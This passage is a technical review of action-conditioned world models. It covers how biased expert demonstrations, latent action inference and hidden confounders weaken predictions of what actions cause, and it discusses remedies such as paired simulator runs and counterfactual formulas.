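Real experts vary a little, so ignoring the action increases a model's training error. The increase is smaller when the expert is more consistent, so training does less to make the model use the action. Yu proves that a predictor that doesn't receive the action has an unavoidable error equal to the information the action carries about the outcome, given the history. On the line, this error is one bit per step if the agent is equally likely to go either way, 0.29 bits if the expert moves left 5% of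 the time, and about 0.01 bits if the expert moves left once in a thousand steps.

Some robots use world-action models, which are designed to predict what will happen next without being given an action, then infer an action that fits the prediction. Yu shows that, with ideal training on demonstrations, such a robot chooses each action with the same probability as a plain imitator. The prediction can make learning easier, but it doesn't compare the results of different actions.

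### Familiar parts in rare combinations

Nam and colleagues built a benchmark, AnyGoal, from four existing tasks and eight variants of them. Each variant keeps the same physics and changes only the goal. They trained every model only on the base task.

| Base task | What the expert does | Variant with free movement | Variants with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Goes through a gap to a target in the next room | TR-Route: follow a route with one turn | None |
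| Push-T | Pushes the block into the target position | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the target, facing the opposite way. Anti-goal: push the block away from the target |
| Insert-Peg | Puts a peg into a slot with a robot arm | Avoid-Peg: move around the slot without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube | Picks up a cube and places it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without the cube | Cube-Diagonal: hold the cube by opposite edges |

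A model could fail a new task simply because the task contains positions or movements that never occurred in training. To rule this out, the researchers checked each factor, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action. Every factor met their criteria, which required the variant's values to lie within the range of the training data and at least 95% of them to pass each of two tests for unusual values.

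They then combined the action, the agent's state and the state of the objects into one list of numbers, and estimated how much of each variant fell in well-covered parts of the training data. Low overlap means familiar values appear in rare combinations. This is a rougher check, since the list has up to 33 numbers and density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. It also doesn't distinguish a rare action in a common situation from a rare situation, such as a block lying at an odd angle in a familiar place. Only the rare action comes directly from how the expert chose actions.

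### Planning and prediction results

In each test, a planner started from a recorded situation and had to reach the one the recorded agent had reached 25 steps later. It tried many action sequences inside the model and carried out the best one, with one chance to plan again. Some models received only images, while others received the true state instead, such as the exact positions and angles of the agent and the block.

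The table gives the percentage of successful plans. The true-state model shown here has the same kind of prediction network as LeWorldModel.

| Task | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor World Model (images) | DINO-WM (images) | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
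| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
| Insert-Peg | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Cube | 31 | 73 | 60 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 19 |

When the model was given the true state, planning succeeded at least as often in every free-movement variant as in the base task, and less often in every contact variant. Two other true-state models showed the same pattern. Results for the models that used images were much less consistent. Two of these, DriftWorld and IRASim, generate full images of the future. DriftWorld's success rate fell from 43% on Push-T to zero on Avoid-T. IRASim succeeded only 5% of the time on Push-T, so its zero on Avoid-T is weak evidence about the effect of changing the goal.

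Prediction errors separate the two kinds of variant more sharply. Nam and colleagues report the error on each base task and the ratio by which it changed. Multiplying the two gives these mean squared errors for a forecast five steps ahead:

| Variant | LeWorldModel, base → variant | True state, base → variant | Ratio for true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route (free) | 0.065 → 0.070 | 0.0000047 → 0.0000002 | 0.05 |
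| Avoid-T (free) | 0.0074 → 0.011 | 0.000005 → 0.000006 | 1.2 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 0.0007 → 0.0049 | 0.0035 → 0.0051 | 1.5 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 0.0043 → 0.097 | 0.000056 → 0.00078 | 14 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 0.0074 → 0.060 | 0.000005 → 0.0024 | 476 |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 0.0074 → 0.036 | 0.000005 → 0.00026 | 52 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 0.0007 → 0.0032 | 0.0035 → 0.19 | 54 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 0.0043 → 0.0073 | 0.000056 → 0.053 | 940 |

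The two models' errors are on different scales because LeWorldModel predicts its own compressed description of the image. In the true-state column, contact raised the error by one to three orders of magnitude.

A ratio can be large because the starting error was very small, or small because the starting error was already high. One of the other true-state models had an error of 0.052 on the ordinary Cube task, and its error fell by about 40% on Cube-Diagonal. The model was inaccurate on both tasks, so this drop is not evidence of robustness.

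A larger error doesn't always make a plan fail, either. In Cube-Hop, the true-state model's error rose 14-fold, yet the planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 30% on the base task. The planner needs to find only one of the many ways to move a gripper through empty space. With LeWorldModel on Avoid-T, however, the error rose by less than half and planning collapsed.

### Measuring whether a model uses the action

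To see whether a model had stopped using the action, Nam and colleagues kept the situation fixed and swapped in other actions. They define action sensitivity as the average change this causes:

S(s) = (1 / number of substitute actions) × Σ_a′ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here a is the recorded action, a′ is a substitute, and φ is the model's internal representation after it has processed the situation and the action. For Push-T, the nine substitutes were small moves in eight directions and no move. In the line example, if φ is the predicted position and the substitutes are left and right, sensitivity is 1 − k, which is 1 for the correct model and 0 for the model that ignores the action.

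In all four base tasks, sensitivity was lower where the goal strongly constrained the expert's actions, as expected from the formula for T^π. This happened far from the block in Push-T and, in TwoRoom, where experts head for the gap between the rooms.

Low sensitivity does not prove that a prediction is wrong, as Nam and colleagues point out. The action matters less in some situations. In Push-T, a small move next to the block can shift and turn the block as well as the agent, while the same move far from the block shifts only the agent. A perfect model might therefore also be less sensitive far from the block. Comparing each sensitivity score with the change that the same substitute actions cause in the simulator would help show whether a low score reflects a model error.

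A move in TwoRoom has the same effect everywhere except against a wall, so lower sensitivity in that environment is harder to explain without some reliance on the expert's habits. Planning with LeWorldModel still succeeded 81% of the time on the new route, so the reliance was only partial.

### Biased actions, images or contact

The Push-T demonstrations contain the same expert habits whether a model receives images or the true state. Planning with the true state succeeded every time on Avoid-T, so biased action choice alone was not enough to make planning fail in free movement.

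When a model works from images, the agent and the block can each be in a familiar place but together form an image the model has never seen. The encoder, which turns images into compact descriptions, may represent it inaccurately. LeWorldModel's encoder learned from the demonstrations, so their bias could also have affected which details it kept. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because DINO-WM did even worse on Avoid-T with an encoder that other researchers had trained on a large collection of images.

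The Sensorimotor World Model did not get worse on Avoid-T. It is also trained to infer which action came between two successive descriptions, and an encoder that discarded the agent's movement would fail at this. The result suggests that keeping information about the agent's movement helps, but the model also differs from LeWorldModel in other ways, such as using one past frame instead of three. It dropped from 85% to 32% on Stack-T, so the extra training did not solve the problem of contact.

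Contact was difficult even with the true state. This may be partly because the demonstrations show pushes in only some directions from any given position. Contact is also harder to predict in general, because a small error in where the agent touches the block can send the block the wrong way. A goal such as pulling out a peg may also be harder to reach than putting one in, whatever the training data.

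Training the same models on the same tasks with less biased actions would separate these causes, but Nam and colleagues don't report that comparison. If a model trained that way still failed on Extract-Peg, the main problem would be contact or the task itself. Without that comparison, the results show that expert-trained models fail on new combinations, but not how much of the failure comes from the expert's choice of actions.

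### Which combinations the data must cover

In most tasks, training data can't cover every combination of situation and action, but it may not need to. Suppose the agent and the block can each be in 10 positions and the agent can move in 8 directions, which makes 800 combinations. As long as the agent doesn't touch the block, its next position depends only on its own position and direction, and those have only 80 combinations. Experts who move towards the block in many different games could cover all 80 without ever moving away from it.

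The demonstrations then contain enough information for Avoid-T, provided the model learns that the block has no effect at a distance. A model that instead learns "the agent moves towards the block" fits the same records. Nam and colleagues prove that a model can handle new combinations if it has learned each mechanism correctly, can tell which kind of interaction is occurring, and has seen every relevant input to each mechanism. They present this as a favourable case and do not claim that demonstrations alone will reveal the mechanisms. Contact makes this case less likely, because the result depends on the agent, the block and the action together.

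Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *WHALE*, express the cost of poor coverage as a bound. The error in a policy's estimated value is at most:

2 × R × H² × (error on the training data + L × distance between the new policy and the old ones)

R is the largest possible reward, H is the number of steps, and L is a constant. The first term inside the brackets is the square root of twice the model's average divergence from the truth on the training data. Fitting the model to that data more closely reduces the first term but not the second, which is large when near-expert demonstrations are used to evaluate an unskilled policy. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict a particular model's error.

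### Robot models and actions an expert would not take

Developers increasingly use world models in place of real robots to test and train policies. A policy in training makes mistakes that an expert wouldn't, so the world model has to predict correctly what those mistakes cause. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) argues that current metrics don't measure this ability, although it is the particular benefit of a world model.

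*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a test with 1,750 action sequences from 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Some are the expert's own. The others are expert actions moved to a different starting point, slightly altered expert actions, actions chosen by a learned policy, and feasible actions drawn from a wider range. The researchers ran every sequence in the simulator, including those that failed, and compared the path of the robot's grippers with the path in the model's video.

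In tests, all six models trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on other actions. Their path error, which combines position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of videos with serious visual faults, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Chen, Liu and colleagues then trained the same six models on a broader mixture of actions, with the same number of training updates. This is close to the comparison missing from AnyGoal. Average path errors over the whole test were:

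| Model | Trained on expert actions | Trained on broader actions |
|---|---|---|
| CtrlWorld | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| DreamDojo | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Motus | 0.055 | 0.029 |
| LingBotVA | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The errors fell by 21% to 47%, which is good evidence that narrow action coverage caused a substantial part of them. However, the broader training data contained the same kinds of action sequences as the test, so the models may perform less well on other kinds of actions. The robot also encountered new situations in the new data, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to less biased actions.

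In one case, a policy's actions failed to pick up a cup in the simulator, but the world model generated a video of the robot lifting the cup and pouring out its contents. The researchers consider this consistent with a bias towards the successful behaviour in expert data. A policy that learns from such videos receives credit for actions that don't work. When the researchers followed an existing method to improve a policy on another task using CtrlWorld, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. Visual faults may have contributed to this drop, along with wrong responses to actions.

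The paper's own model, WorldSync, combines broader data with two extra training objectives, one of which uses pairs of runs with similar starts but different later actions. On a ten-task test, broader data alone cut the path error from 0.031 to 0.020, and adding the two objectives cut it to 0.014. Across all 50 tasks, Cosmos-Predict2.5 trained on broader data had a lower path error than WorldSync (0.013 compared with 0.018), but more of its videos had visual faults.

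On four real-robot tasks, policies improved with WorldSync succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often than those improved with CtrlWorld, which was trained on expert demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so its standard error is up to 10 points. The comparison changes the model, its objectives and its training data together, so it is stronger evidence for the whole method than for any one part.

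### Actions inferred from video

Because robot recordings with exact actions are expensive and videos of people handling objects are plentiful, many developers train a latent action model. This model takes two successive frames and produces a short list of numbers to stand for the action between them. A second network learns to rebuild the later frame from the earlier frame and those numbers. The world model then learns from video, with these inferred actions in place of real ones.

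In this procedure, the numbers can encode more than the action. Suppose a person lifts a cup while the camera drifts left. Information about the drift helps rebuild the second frame, so it is likely to enter the inferred action. The drift is then a common cause of the inferred "action" and the next image. This contamination comes from how the model infers the action rather than from an expert's biased choice, so it would happen even if the person had moved at random.

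*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the latent action model behind DreamDojo by giving it the same frame twice. The inferred action should have been close to zero because nothing had moved, but it was 0.527 times the size of a typical action. Shifting a frame by three pixels, as a slight camera movement might, also produced an inferred action more than half the typical size. The model inferred more similar latent actions for two different actions from the same video than for two examples of the same action from different videos.

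Their correction, CD-LAM, adds three objectives to the training:

1. Errors in rebuilding the person, robot or handled object count 50 times as much as errors in the background.
2. Actions with the same label, such as "pour" or "open", should get similar numbers even in different scenes, and actions with different labels should get different ones.
3. An unchanged frame should produce an inferred action close to zero. This objective also limits how much information the numbers can carry.

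The response to an unchanged frame fell from 0.527 to 0.043. The third objective trains the model to reduce this response, so the drop shows that the training worked but does not show that the world model now follows actions better.

Tests of the world model itself provide better evidence. Wei and colleagues adapted the model to real robot commands and then gave it a command of zero. The average leftover motion fell from 10.7 pixels to 5.0 in the smaller of two versions and from 9.4 to 2.2 in the larger. When the model received the robot's recorded commands, the error in the predicted motion fell by 35% in the smaller version and 30% in the larger. Transferring commands from another video is a harder test of whether the action determines the motion, and the gain was smaller. The error fell from 24.4 to 22.6 pixels in the smaller version and from 24.8 to 21.1 in the larger.

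Removing the third objective unexpectedly reduced the error in the robot's motion slightly, from 17.2 to 16.1 pixels, even though the response to camera movement rose about fivefold. Making the inferred action less sensitive to camera movement therefore doesn't guarantee better control. Image quality is also a poor guide to control, since a standard measure of it explained only 14% of the variation in motion error across individual videos.

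The repair requires masks that separate people and objects from the background, and rough action labels for some of the videos. Only the last stage needs recorded robot commands, and it used about 300 hours of them. For the correction itself, one hour of video gave about 80% of the improvement from 1,000 hours.

### When a driving model's forecast is interventional

Driving world models take a recent history of camera images (H) and a proposed path for the car (the action a′), and generate a video of what might follow (Y). In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) conclude that P(Y | H, a′) equals P(Y | H, do(a′)) only if the actions in the training logs carry no information about the world beyond what is in H.

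Drivers can easily break this condition by reacting to something the camera missed. Suppose a hazard is hidden from the camera in 1% of moments. Drivers brake in 90% of those moments and in 1% of all others. A model trained on these logs would learn:

P(hazard | brake) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099) = 0.48

P(hazard | don't brake) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9801) = 0.001

The model would generate a hazard in almost half of its videos when the planner's chosen action is braking, but in only one in a thousand when it is driving on. The true rate is one in a hundred for both actions, because a planner's choice doesn't change what is hidden. The model would therefore make driving on look about ten times safer than it is.

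Even a correct interventional forecast doesn't answer every "what if" question. After an incident, an investigator may want to know what would have happened in that same episode if the car had braked earlier. This is a counterfactual, and it has to take account of what the recording went on to show. If w stands for everything about the world that matters, including cars still out of sight, and F for the rest of the recording, the two quantities are:

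Forecast for an action: Σ_w P(Y | w, a′) × P(w | H)

Counterfactual for this episode: Σ_w P(Y | w, a′) × P(w | H, F)

Suppose a red car came out of a side street just after the history H ended. The recording shows the car, so it should also appear in the counterfactual video. A model that receives only H has no information about it.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues measured the gap with 186 cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran each scene with the original driving, with the alternative driving, and with the alternative driving but without the event, such as a car pulling out. They scored each generated video from 0 (matching the alternative run without the event) to 1 (matching the alternative run with the event). Two existing models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31.

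The researchers then used the rest of the recording to place what the camera had seen into the new viewpoint, and let the unchanged models fill in the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Placing the recorded images alone gave 0.68 and 0.67, so almost all of the gain came from that step, and the models did not become better at predicting the effects of actions.

These scores do not measure confounding, since even a perfect interventional model would miss a car that the history gave no sign of. The test covers only one second after the change of action, and the other vehicles follow a fixed script. Over a longer period, other drivers would react to the car's new path, so copying their recorded movements would give the wrong answer.

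## Paired simulator runs and a test that reverses the correlation

A log records one action for each moment, but a simulator can return to a saved moment and run a different action, which shows directly what the choice of action changed. Do-JEPA, a training method from September 2026, trains world models on pairs of such runs. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of model that predicts a compact description of the next image instead of the image itself. LeWorldModel, which did badly on Avoid-T, is a JEPA.

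### Four objects on a ring

Do-JEPA first uses a synthetic system in which every cause is known. The system has four objects on a ring and three nuisance variables. An action strikes one object, and the motion passes around the ring from object to object. A hidden context sets the nuisance variables and biases the behaviour policy, so the nuisances and the action have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data, although the action does not affect the nuisances. The test data reverse this correlation.

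| Design choice | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The action gives a point of contact and a direction, but doesn't name the object | Whether the model can work out where the action enters |
| Only the struck object moves in the first step | The direct effect, separate from effects that arrive later |
| The action never changes the nuisances | False effects, since any predicted change in a nuisance is an error |
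| The hidden context drives both the action and the nuisances | Correlation without causation |
| The test reverses the correlation | Reliance on that correlation |

Reversing a correlation is a harsher test than removing it. Suppose a nuisance variable takes two equally common values and matches the direction of the action in 97.5% of training cases, a correlation of 0.95. A model that predicts the direction from the nuisance variable alone would be right 97.5% of the time in training, 50% of the time in a test that removes the correlation, and 2.5% of the time in a test that reverses it.

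### Running the same moment twice

To make a training pair, a program saves the simulator's complete state and runs the simulator with an action a. It then restores the state and runs the simulator again with the same random noise and a reference action, usually no action, so the two runs differ only because of the action.

Write z^a and z^0 for the model's descriptions of the two results, and put a hat on its predictions. The effect loss is:

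effect loss = ‖(ẑ^a − ẑ^0) − (z^a − z^0)‖²

Suppose a light is usually at brightness 0.9 when the policy pushes an object and at 0.1 when it doesn't. A model could learn that pushing brightens the light by 0.8. In paired runs that both start with the light at 0.9, the light stays at 0.9 with or without the push. The true difference is zero, so the model's prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.8² = 0.64.

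Training on both runs separately would also penalise this mistake, but the effect loss puts more weight on it. If a model's prediction is 5 units too high in both runs, the squared errors add up to 50, but the predicted difference is exact, so the error doesn't harm a planner comparing the two actions. If the prediction is 5 units too high in one run and 5 too low in the other, the squared errors still add up to 50, but the predicted difference is off by 10, which makes the effect loss 100 and harms the planner's comparison.

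Do-JEPA adds the effect loss to the ordinary loss for predicting what happens next. Depending on the test, it also uses some of these:

- The support loss trains the model to identify where the action enters, using each variable's share of the immediate change between the two runs.
- The propagation loss trains it to recognise where the effect travels, using the order in which variables start to respond.
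- The invariance losses penalise predicted effects on variables that did not respond. They also penalise predicted effects that change when only a nuisance changes.

### Finding where the action enters

One model had a sparse mask, which encourages it to let the action enter through as few variables as possible. Without labels from paired runs, the mask selected a nuisance variable in every test case. With the support loss, it selected the struck object in 1,999 of 2,000 cases.

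The developers report no version of the ring system trained without the correlation, so the result doesn't show how much of the original error the correlation caused. An easier version with three objects and one light suggests that it was not the only cause. The hidden context again influenced both the light and the actions, but a sparse mask without paired labels assigned only 2.6% of the action to the light. On the ring, the models with and without the support loss also used different settings for how sharply the mask concentrates on one variable, so the jump to 99.95% reflects both changes.

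Prediction error would not have revealed the mistake. On the ring, the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where the action enters. In the easier system, a model without a mask and a model with the support loss had almost the same prediction error (0.00280 and 0.00276), but the model without a mask predicted an effect on the light that was 282 times as large.

The propagation loss let the model recover all four links of the ring exactly in each of three training runs. This depended on data that showed each stage of the motion. When the developers hid up to four stages between observations in a six-object version, the score for recovering direct links (maximum 1) fell from 0.999 to 0.337, while prediction error hardly changed. If A moves B and B moves C between two observations, the data look the same as if A had moved both.

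A reversed correlation can also make a model's overall forecast much worse while barely harming its prediction of the action's effect. In a version of Push-T where the model received noisy readings of positions and angles instead of images, three nuisance variables correlated with how the agent touched the block, again at 0.95 in training and reversed at test. The overall error of a model trained with the effect and propagation losses tripled, but its error in the action's effect rose by only 2%. Penalising predictions that changed with the nuisances lowered the overall error on the reversed data by 44% and 55% in two training runs, but raised it by about 4% on data like the training set.

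### Results from images

With images, the developers compared a model trained with the effect loss to a control that received the same pairs of runs but learned to predict each run separately. Because both models had the pairs, the comparison isolates the value of training on the difference between runs and doesn't measure the value of having the pairs.

The developers further trained a released version of LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs from Push-T. The effect loss gave a 28.4% lower error in the predicted effect than the control, and ordinary predictions improved too. These errors are in each model's own internal units, so the developers also translated the predictions into movements of the block. Measured this way, the gain depended on which actions the pairs contained. In cases where the block moved, the advantage shrank to 7% on pairs like the training pairs. On pairs with a different mix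 of actions, the effect loss did about 3% worse than the control. When the developers trained on natural sequences of expert actions instead, the error in block movement was 13.5% lower than the control's on new sequences of the same kind.

A test in CausalWorld, a simulator in which a three-fingered robot pushes a block, reversed the visual correlation and changed the physics. The figures below are averages over three separately generated datasets, compared with the control. Effect error covers only the pairs in which the choice of action changed how the block moved.

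| Change at test | Effect error | Ordinary prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Visual correlation reversed | 3.9% lower | 52.8% higher |
| Different mass and friction, correlation removed | 20.3% lower | 51.5% higher |
| Different mass and friction, correlation reversed | 19.5% lower | 51.1% higher |

The gain from the effect loss was smallest when only the correlation was reversed, and it appeared in only two of the three datasets. The image results are therefore better evidence that the effect loss helps when the physics changes than that it stops the model from relying on a misleading cue.

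Training the whole model with the effect loss from the start caused the large drop in ordinary accuracy. When the developers instead added the loss briefly to an already trained model, ordinary error changed by between −4% and +2%, and effect error still fell by about 13% under the changed physics.

An earlier version of this benchmark had a selection problem of its own. The program had collected cases where the block responded and cases where it didn't in separate batches, and the starting positions and actions alone largely predicted whether the block would respond. The developers rebuilt the data by choosing the starting position and action first, then recording the result.

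Another test added a pattern to the border of the Push-T images that correlated with how the agent touched the block. The best remedy was to add copies of each scene with a different pattern and the same physics, which breaks the correlation in the data. With these copies alone, the control's error in the block's response was 16.8 pixels, compared with 17.9 for Do-JEPA, which used the copies and the extra losses. In a single preliminary run, adding the copies had cut the control's error from 20.5 pixels to 16.8.

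Better effect predictions did not improve planning either. Training all of LeWorldModel on the pairs reduced planning success on Push-T from 94% to 54% with the effect loss and to 58% without it. The developers avoided this drop by leaving the original model unchanged and adding a small correction that is always zero for the reference action. Over 600 trials, planning succeeded 87.7% of the time with the corrected model and 87.8% with the original.

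### What paired runs require

The method needs a simulator that can save and restore its full state. In an early version of the Push-T data, the program restored the objects' positions but not the physics engine's record of their collisions, so repeated runs came out differently. Each pair also requires two runs. The support and propagation losses need a model that represents each object separately.

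Real trials cannot share their noise or start from exactly the same state. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows how much precision is lost as a result when comparing two plans. If the two plans' results have equal variance and a correlation of ρ under shared conditions, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, 100 paired comparisons are as informative as 1,000 unpaired ones.

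Two other papers also use paired runs. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a model to predict the difference between paired runs directly, so it never has to predict random events that both runs share. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, create pairs inside a learned video model by giving two runs the same random numbers but different actions. They demonstrate the method only in a small environment.

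Paired runs also provide a stricter test than action sensitivity, which measures how much a prediction changes with the action. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five actions from the same simulator state and compared the resulting changes with those predicted by Prophet, a video world model for robots. Prophet's predictions changed by about the right amount, but often in the wrong way. It could show the arm moving as commanded while the object ended up where a different action would have put it.

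For each of four alternative actions, the researchers checked whether the predicted change resembled that action's true result more than the results of the other three. In scenes kept out of training, it did 55% of the time. Training a small add-on with the differences between paired runs raised the figure to 71%. A control add-on trained with the outcomes assigned to the wrong actions did not improve it. On a real robot, policies trained in the repaired model succeeded 76.5% of the time across four scenes, compared with 46.0% for policies trained in the original.

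### Wind that the operator can feel

*Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026) gives the example of a person who steers a vehicle remotely and adjusts for wind that the model can't detect. The recorded command then carries information about the wind.

Suppose a drone moves one metre left or right on command, and the wind pushes it another metre in either direction with equal probability. The operator steers against the wind 90% of the time. After a command to go right, the drone usually stays where it was, because the wind cancels the command, but 10% of the time it moves two metres:

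Average after "right" = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 metres

Likewise, the average after "left" is −0.2 metres. A model fitted to these records will predict that changing the command from left to right moves the drone 0.4 metres to the right, when the true difference is two metres.

The model can learn the average effect of each command correctly even if its images don't reveal the wind. This works if the autopilot steers using only those images and independent random variation, because it then can't react to the hidden wind. The autopilot must also try both commands often enough in the relevant situations.

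### What random actions cannot settle

Now suppose a coin flip chooses the command. The model will correctly learn that, on average, "right" moves the drone one metre right and "left" moves it one metre left. On one flight, the command was "right" and the drone moved two metres right. How far would it have moved on that same flight if the command had been "left"?

The answer depends on what causes the extra metre. In the table, positive numbers are metres to the right, and each command's two results are equally likely.

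| Hidden cause | Results of "right" | Results of "left" | What "left" would have done on this flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind of one metre, either way | 0 or +2 | −2 or 0 | 0 |
| Faulty motor that delivers nothing or double | 0 or +2 | −2 or 0 | −2 |

Randomised flights with these two commands would produce the same data in both cases, however many were flown. Each flight uses only one of the commands, so the data determine the average effect of each command but not how a flight's result under one command pairs with the result it would have had under the other.

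Half-strength commands would expose this particular motor, because its results would vary less. But Balestriero and colleagues prove that the general problem remains even with unlimited data on every command. For example, a disturbance that always reversed direction when the command did would leave the same records as ordinary wind at every command strength. A paired simulator run can tell the two apart because it keeps the disturbance fixed.

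Training on paired runs does not by itself teach a model to answer such questions. Do-JEPA's model receives the situation and the action, but not the outcome of the flight in question. Because the effect loss is a squared error, the model's best prediction is the average effect over all the disturbances missing from its input.

The distinction matters when a new action helps on average but harms some cases. With random assignment in the worked example of hard and easy cases, 70% of treated cases and 60% of untreated cases succeed. Treatment could produce these rates without ever turning a success into a failure, or it could turn success into failure in as many as 30% of cases and failure into success in 40%. Knowing which cases are hard lowers the limit on harm from 30% to 25%, because treatment can cause failure in at most 40% of hard cases and 10% of easy ones.

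Yang and colleagues propose a planner that limits this probability of harm by comparing actions under the same simulated conditions. Its estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what the two outcomes share, which can't be determined from the data. They describe experiments to test the planner, including one where the behaviour policy uses information hidden from the model, but report no results.

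### Using the outcome to infer the disturbance

Balestriero and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption from physics: the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. The difference between what happened and what the model predicted is then the contribution of the disturbance, and it would have been nearly the same under another action:

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

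For the drone, this gives 2 + (−1) − 1 = 0, which is correct if the cause was wind. It is wrong if the cause was the faulty motor, because that disturbance multiplies the command instead of adding to it.

Even separate forces can interact. For instance, a command may move a boat into a different current. Over a short step the boat has little time to get there, so the error is small. Under the paper's conditions, the squared error, as a share of the variation caused by the disturbance, shrinks with the square of the step's duration.

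The researchers tested the formula on images from simulators, using models trained only on ordinary runs with one action each. On four simulators, it explained 86% to 96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38% to 46% for the same models without the observed outcome. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the observed outcome explained about half. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the formula needed 16 times as much data to reach 90% to 94%.

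After an event had occurred, they also used the formula to look for the action that would have reached a goal in that same event. The chosen action reached the goal in 35% to 69% of events. A planner that had the true simulator but did not know the outcome reached it in 14% to 23%.

The method failed when the assumption did not hold. When a fault scaled the robot's commands, the formula explained at most 11% of the variation, while the same model's ordinary forecasts explained about 41%. The method also failed for the speed of the block in Push-T, because the disturbance could determine whether the agent touched the block. Using exact average predictions from the simulator did not help with block speed.

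In all these tests, the recorded action was chosen at random, so the operator's reaction to the wind could not distort the predictions. If it had, the formula would have passed the error on to its result. With the biased records from the first drone example, the formula would predict that a command to go left would have moved the drone 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6 metres to the right on that flight, when the true answer is zero. Balestriero and colleagues did not test data from operators who perceived more than the log recorded, and they leave this to future work.
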